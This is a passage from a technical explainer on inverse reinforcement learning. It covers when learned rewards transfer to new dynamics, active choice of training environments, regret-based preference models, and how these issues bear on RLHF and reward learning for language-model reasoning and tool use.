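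Counting shows how much work that is. A state-only reward for 20 states has 20 entries, and the expert's behaviour supplies 80 numbers. Cao and colleagues show that the surplus can also expose a wrong assumption. If the true reward is state-only, the log-odds between any two actions depend only on where the actions lead:

log π_E(a|s) − log π_E(b|s) = γ( E[v(s') after a] − E[v(s') after b] )

This gives 80 equations for 20 unknown values. If no choice of v satisfies them, no state-only reward can explain the expert. A cyclist who avoids ringing the bell would fail this test, because the cyclist is less likely to ring it than not, even though both actions lead to the same place. Passing is weaker evidence that the reward is state-only, because an action-dependent reward could happen to produce the same behaviour.

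The theorems about two environments assume that both experts have the same reward for each state and action. If the true reward depends on the next state, its average for a given state and action changes with the dynamics, and the experts no longer share the same 100 state-action rewards. In this example, a reward that also depends on the next state has 2,000 entries, compared with 160 numbers from two experts. An engineer can often avoid the problem by attaching the reward to the state where the agent arrives, as the Safe and Risky example does with its prizes.

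### Choosing where to watch

Environments differ greatly in what they reveal about the reward, so it makes sense to choose them. Amin and Singh studied this choice in 2016 for perfectly optimal experts. Cao and colleagues summarise their result as showing that watching such an expert in suitably chosen environments identifies a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale factor. The scale stays unknown because doubling every reward doesn't change what a perfectly optimal expert does.

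Villin and colleagues study how to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. The learner chooses one set of dynamics at a time from a fixed list, and a soft-optimal expert then demonstrates the task under those dynamics. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner has to estimate the weights.

The method first measures how much demonstrations in each environment reveal about each direction in which the weights could change. A few demonstrations are enough to estimate the weights along a direction if a small change in that direction would noticeably alter the expert's policy. No number of demonstrations will help if the change wouldn't alter the policy at all, as with the gap between the fair coin's two prizes. Demonstrations also reveal little when the expert takes one action 99.9% of the time, because a modest change in the reward would barely affect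 the expert's behavior.

The full procedure has two phases.

1. In the warm-up phase, the learner takes each environment in turn, because it doesn't yet know enough about the reward to judge which ones are informative.
2. In the active phase, the learner fits the reward to all the demonstrations so far. For each available environment, it compares the information a new demonstration would provide with the information already collected, and looks for the direction with the largest ratio. It then watches the expert in the environment where that ratio is highest.

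In the coin example, a learner who has watched the fair coin many times would switch to the bent one. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues use a variant of the second step that combines the gains in all directions instead of taking only the largest.

### What the guarantee covers

Villin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss under any dynamics P is at most of the order of

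d⋆ · d_U / (number of demonstrations) + B² · g⊥(P)

ignoring logarithms. Here d_U is the number of reward directions that the available environments can reveal between them, and d⋆ is a related dimension that accounts for noise in the demonstrations. B limits the size of the weights. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the first term.

The second term doesn't shrink. The quantity g⊥(P) measures how much the best policy under P depends on reward directions that none of the available environments reveal. A learner with only fair coins available would have this bias for a coin that always wins. Adding a suitable environment to the list can reduce the bias, but selecting better from the existing list can't. The bias is zero for dynamics already on the list.

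The number of environments on the list affects only the warm-up. If the learner instead cycled through the environments throughout, the analysis would give a bound with the number of environments in place of d_U. Active selection therefore has the better guarantee only when there are more environments than directions to learn.

### Results in unseen environments

In the main experiment, the learner could choose from 10 randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested the result under 1,000 new dynamics and recorded the largest loss. They repeated this with 20 random seeds. In the "evenly different" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two environments. In the "unevenly different" sets, some environments resembled each other and others differed from the rest. The table gives the average largest loss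 multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

| Method | Evenly different training set | Unevenly different training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (an earlier active method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
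| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME (one policy meant to work under all dynamics) | 4.91 | 24.47 |

When the environments were equally different from one another, nearly all the benefit came from using more than one. Taking them in turn cut the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and actively choosing among them cut it only slightly further, to 2.86. Here the active learner divided its demonstrations almost equally among the environments.

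Active selection helped much more when some environments differed from the rest more than others did. Taking the environments in turn reduced the loss from 24.36 to 19.59, while active selection reduced it to 12.63. The active learner mostly chose environments that shared a lot with the rest, plus the one most unlike the others. The guarantee doesn't predict this advantage, because these lists had only 10 environments, fewer than the number of directions to learn, so the experiment is better evidence for active selection than the theorem.

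In both kinds of set, behavioural cloning did better than a reward learned in one environment. With demonstrations from only one environment, copying the expert's policy would therefore have lost less here than learning a reward and retraining. GAIL did worst. Villin and colleagues' protocol used GAIL's reward to train a new policy for each test, so the poor result fits the earlier argument that GAIL's discriminator is not a reusable reward.

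Active selection without the warm-up had the lowest loss in both columns, although the guarantee covers only the version with the warm-up. The right length for the warm-up depends on the unknown reward, so it can't be computed from the theory. Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up and concluded that this was probably too long.

In a control set where all the environments revealed the same things about the reward, all the methods did about equally well on the training environments, including those that simply imitate the expert.

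### Learning from an impossible maze

The second experiment used 100 small mazes with randomly placed walls. Each had 49 positions and three goals, whose rewards were the same in every maze. The expert earned a reward for reaching a goal and waiting there. Active selection without a warm-up reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60.

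The active learner often chose mazes that were impossible to solve. If walls block all three goals but leave the rest of the maze open, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random. This shows the learner that all the positions the expert can reach have the same reward. Blocking the goals removes any usefulness a position has as a step towards one. A learner that saw only solvable mazes would have to separate that usefulness from the position's reward, and confusing the two is what causes entanglement.

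This might not work as well with human experts. Someone stuck in an unsolvable maze may search systematically, repeat failed routes or give up, and the model would incorrectly represent any of these as a preference for certain positions.

All of these environments are small enough to store in tables, and the experts were simulated, with a known temperature. Each time the learner updates the reward, it also has to find a separate optimal policy for every environment it has used. Villin and colleagues suggest extending the method to neural networks by treating a network's last hidden layer as the features, but leave this to future work. They didn't include AIRL in the comparison, so we can't tell how well a state-only reward learned in one environment would have done.

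ConTraIRL, Gui and colleagues' contrastive method, also relies on varied dynamics. It transfers to new pairings of goals and dynamics that were each seen in training. This is a narrower test than transfer to 1,000 unseen dynamics, but the setting is more realistic. The rank condition applies to tables of states and actions, so an engineer can't use it directly to check whether ConTraIRL's training examples vary enough.

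### Using the target environment during learning

An engineer who knows where the new agent will work can also take that environment into account while learning the reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two estimation methods. Both use demonstrations from the original environment and recorded transitions, without rewards, from the new one.

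The usual method estimates the reward from the demonstrations, then holds it fixed while solving for the best policy in the new environment. Any error in the fixed reward carries over directly into the values computed there. The coupled method solves the equations for both environments as one problem, so the estimate for the original environment can adjust to what matters in the new one.

Hao and colleagues prove that coupling cancels the first-order effect of one kind of error, the amount by which the estimated values fail to satisfy the original environment's Bellman equation. If that error is 0.1, the sequential method passes on an error roughly proportional to 0.1, while the coupled method passes on one roughly proportional to its square, 0.01. Other errors remain in both methods, including those from limited data about the new environment. Hao and colleagues report that experiments in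 a simulator of sepsis treatment agree with the theory.

Coupling reduces estimation error but does not determine which of the many rewards that explain the expert is correct. To select one, Hao and colleagues fix the average reward in each state under a chosen anchor policy, which generalizes the anchor action that economists use. With unlimited data, the coupled and sequential methods converge to the same answer, but the choice of anchor limits how accurate that answer is. The coupled method also needs demonstrations that cover the states and actions the new agent will use, which may be hard to get if a new route passes through places the expert never visited. The sequential method has the practical advantage that one team can learn the reward before anyone has data from the new environment.

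When no second environment is available and no anchor is credible, the engineer still has to choose a reward. Villin and colleagues point to work by Lazzati and Metelli, including a 2025 paper on "reward centroids", that looks for a choice robust to the remaining ambiguity. In the coin example, suppose an observer has seen only the fair coin and knows that both prizes are between 0 and 10. The prizes must average 5, so the prize for winning could be anything from 0 to 10. If the new coin always wins, an agent that picks Safe can lose at most 4 compared with the best choice, while one that picks Risky can lose up to 6. An agent that wants to limit its worst loss should therefore pick Safe. The centre of the possible prizes, 5 for winning and 5 for losing, is the entangled reward, and it also favours Safe.

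## Does the same problem arise with human preferences and language models?

The same problem can arise if people compare behaviour by how good each decision was rather than by how much reward it collected. An algorithm that assumes people are adding up rewards will then learn the advantage function, which depends on the dynamics of the training environment. This matters little for a language model that only writes text, because the dynamics of writing never change, but it can matter for one that uses tools or talks with people.

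### Two models of what people compare

Someone who can't demonstrate a task can often still tell which of two attempts is better. In preference learning, a person watches two short clips of behaviour, called segments, and picks one. The learner has a function g that scores each step, and it models the choice as

P(first segment preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

where Δ is the sum of g over the first segment minus its sum over the second. Training adjusts g until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

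In the usual model, g is the reward. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that g is the advantage instead. A segment's score is then the negative of its regret, the total amount by which its actions fell short of the best ones available.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two clips that have equal sums of reward. In our cyclist's terms, both clips start five steps from the office and show two steps, each with a reward of −1. One cyclist rides towards the office and the other rides away from it. Both clips sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each equally often. But the first cyclist ends three steps from the office and the second ends seven steps away. The second clip therefore has a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts that people will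 choose the first clip 98% of the time.

The 2022 paper found that regret fits people's choices better than summed reward. But the task in that study was deterministic, so it couldn't test whether people ignore luck, as the regret model predicts. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) accepts the finding but notes that summed reward remains appealing because it makes rewards simpler to learn.

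### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

Suppose people judge by regret, but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. Both preference models use the same formula and training loss, so the program runs identically under either assumption. With enough data, g converges to the advantage, up to an added constant. The engineer then calls g a reward and trains a policy on it.

In the training environment, exact advantages do no harm because they leave the optimal policies unchanged. Knox and colleagues point out that the discount factor then no longer matters, and that reinforcement learning becomes unnecessary because a policy that takes the highest-scoring action in each state is already optimal.

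Reinforcement learning on the advantage is at least fast. In 100 random gridworlds, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned more efficiently from a function fitted to 100,000 simulated preferences than from the true reward, and it learned fastest from the exact advantages.

Errors in the learned function can do more damage. When both segments have the same length, adding a constant to every score leaves Δ unchanged, so the preferences don't determine that constant. Suppose the cyclist can ride around a block of four streets, with a reward of −1 for each street. The value terms cancel around the loop, so the exact advantages add up to −4. If the learned scores are all too high by 1.5, a lap adds up to +2 and the new agent circles forever.

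Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 gridworlds of at most ten cells. They compared reinforcement learning on the learned function with taking the highest-scoring action, varying the number of preferences, the segment length and the noise. The two approaches performed equally well in 1,005 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of the other 75, they had correctly predicted which approach would do better, based on whether the best loop had a positive total and whether the optimal policy ends the episode. In the remaining two runs, both approaches were nearly optimal.

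Subtracting the highest score in each state removed the difference in all 90 gridworlds. Knox and colleagues don't recommend this, because it could change the optimal policies if people compare sums. They prefer to let segments continue past the end of an episode with steps that have zero reward, which moves the highest score in each state closer to 0. According to the main text and the appendix, this improves the policies trained on the learned function. The captions of the two figures showing this comparison have the other approach doing better, which looks like a labelling error.

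All the preferences in these experiments came from a simulated judge that followed the regret model. The results therefore show what happens if people judge by regret. The evidence that people judge this way comes from the 2022 study.

A preference-based reward can also fail in its original environment, even when the judge compares sums rather than regret. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) simulated such a judge on Half-Cheetah, then froze each learned reward and trained new policies on it. The more the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, the better it performed and the worse the new policies did. They suggest that the well-trained policy produced mostly good clips, so the reward was poorly fitted to the clumsy behaviour of an untrained policy. AIRL had the same coverage problem in the second maze test.

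### When the dynamics change

None of the experiments on advantages mistaken for rewards changes the environment's dynamics. Knox and colleagues mention better generalisation to new dynamics only as a reason to learn a real reward, and they suggest an algorithm that does so by assuming that human preferences reflect regret.

According to the theory in the earlier sections, an agent trained on exact advantages repeats the old policy, whether the advantages came from demonstrations or preferences. In the blocked-route example, someone who judged clips by regret before the barrier went up would prefer Left, and a new agent trained on the learned scores would still go Left afterwards.

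Even if the learner assumes the correct preference model, no number of comparisons from one environment can distinguish the true reward from its advantage function. Regret-based preferences depend only on advantages, and the advantage function, treated as a reward, has itself as its advantages, so both rewards produce the same preferences. Knox and colleagues say the regret model has an identifiability property that summed reward lacks, but that property can't extend to new dynamics. The learner still needs a second environment or a restriction on the reward, as it does with demonstrations.

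A judge who compares sums of reward reveals more than one who goes by regret. In the Safe and Risky example, the first judge prefers the run that won to the run that lost, which shows that the prizes differ, while the second is indifferent because both runs contain the same decision. Whether preferences can produce a transferable reward therefore depends partly on what people compare. Preference comparison transferred well in the second maze test, but the labels there came from true sums of reward, so the result may not hold for human judges.

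### Replies as actions

Developers have fine-tuned chat models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 on human preferences. People compare replies, a reward model learns to score them, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model on those scores. Each segment is a single reply, and during policy training the developers treat it as if it had no later consequences, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0.

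Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify for a conversation with many turns. They argue that it makes sense if people judge by regret, because an advantage already includes the expected effect on later turns. The code is the same under both interpretations. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites a 2024 proof that the standard training method follows from either preference model, so the method's success is not evidence for one over the other.

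If the regret interpretation is right, the reward model's scores depend on how users behaved when people made the comparisons. In a hypothetical case, raters might give a high score to a reply that asks the user to clarify a request, because users normally answer. If an engineer then uses the same scores to train an agent for overnight jobs, the agent will still learn to ask, although nobody is there to answer.

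### Tokens, tools and users

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition is deterministic because it just appends that token.

What follows is a derivation, which none of the experiments below tests. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, the luck term in the ideal trajectory score is zero. A finished answer has no future value, so for a soft-optimal expert at temperature 1,

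log π_E(answer | prompt) = total reward − V(prompt)

All answers to the same prompt share the same V(prompt), so this score ranks them correctly. The advantage of each token is the true reward plus ordinary potential shaping. Appending a token also works the same way in every text-only task, so the dynamics don't change in a way that would make an entangled reward fail.

Wu and colleagues suggest combining a learned reward with a penalty for long-winded reasoning. By the same derivation, the shaping would not interfere with that penalty.

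In a related result, *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the expert's tokens, is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The paper also recovers a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model.

Practical methods depart from the ideal score, which can change which answer ranks higher. Wu and colleagues, for example, average the token rewards over an answer when they train the reward model. An answer that totals −12 over 200 tokens then ranks above one that totals −10 over 100 tokens, because its average is higher (−0.06 against −0.10) even though its total is lower.

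Tools reintroduce transitions that the model doesn't control. In *PACT* (2026), a run alternates between text that the agent generates and observations that the tool environment returns. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) also includes replies from users.

The Safe and Risky example applies to language models if Safe means answering from memory and Risky means querying a database that responds half the time. If an engineer later makes the database reliable, an agent trained on the old expert's ideal score will still favour memory.

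A calculator always gives the same output for the same input, so it adds no luck term. Replacing it with a different tool still creates transitions that weren't in the training data. A search engine may always return the same page for the same query, but an expert who can't predict the page has to treat it as random.

### Rewards learned from expert reasoning

Developers often train language models to reason by using a program that checks the final answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, notes that this is possible for only a limited set of tasks. Several groups have therefore used adversarial or inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward from examples of good answers. Their methods differ in how much text each score covers.

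Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, score whole answers. Their critic originally looked at one answer at a time, but they argue that such a critic would end up guessing as the learner approached the expert, which is the same problem GAIL has. They changed the critic to compare the learner's answer with an expert's and allowed it to declare a tie. This critic is harder to reuse because it needs an expert answer to every question.

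*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores each reasoning step. Its discriminator has AIRL's form but not its separate reward and shaping terms, so in theory its score f converges to the log-probability of the reference solutions, which is the entangled version. The paper defines the reward as f minus the learner's own log-probability. That reward would be zero at every step if training reached its ideal end point, so its usefulness for judging steps probably depends on training stopping short of that point.

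Wu and colleagues learn a score for every token but train it on whole answers. They prove that their loss is equivalent to training a discriminator of the form p̂/(p̂ + π) on complete runs, which is GAN-GCL. They found adversarial training unstable, so they treat the learner's correct answers as extra expert data and keep only its failures as negative examples. This requires checking the answers, so the reward doesn't come from demonstrations alone.

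Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) compare the options most directly in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three language models on three sets of questions, with a score for each answer, for every 15 tokens or for every token. One score per answer worked best in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set. Qwen2.5-7B answered 85.8% of school arithmetic problems correctly when trained this way, compared with 38.4% with a score for every token and 70.1% with supervised fine-tuning.

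This reverses the pattern from the robot benchmarks, where whole-trajectory scores did worst. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability of token scores to the critic's mistakes, which add noise to the policy's reward. Their critic also avoids one of GAN-GCL's difficulties. Its formula doesn't include the learner's probabilities, so the score doesn't have to track them. They also label each of the learner's answers by whether it agrees with the expert's final answer, so the learner's writing appears among both the positive and the negative examples. This makes it harder for the critic to succeed by recognising style.

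### Tests of reuse

Wu and colleagues ran the test most similar to the robot experiments. They froze their reward and used it to train a new copy of the same base model on different mathematics problems, without checking the answers. The new policy did about as well as one trained with an answer checker, whereas AIRL's reward failed to train a new policy in the second maze test.

Other tests use the reward to choose among answers that a model has already written. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from one model and scored them with rewards learned with two other models, on the same or different question sets. Choosing the highest-scoring answer beat choosing at random in all 18 pairings, by up to 13 percentage points. Jin and colleagues also report that their reward transfers to answers from other models and to other search methods. Selection is an easier test than training,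 because training can push a policy toward text that the reward scores too highly, while selection is limited to the answers already written.

None of these reuse tests changes the dynamics. A new model or set of questions changes which text the reward has to score, but adding a token still has the same effect. The tests therefore provide evidence about coverage but couldn't have detected entanglement.

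Wu and colleagues leave agentic tasks to future work, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) learns rewards from demonstrations of tool use, with five arithmetic tools and chains of up to five calls. An experimenter could test transfer in this setting by making one of the tools unreliable, training a new policy on the frozen reward, and checking whether the new policy still relied on that tool.
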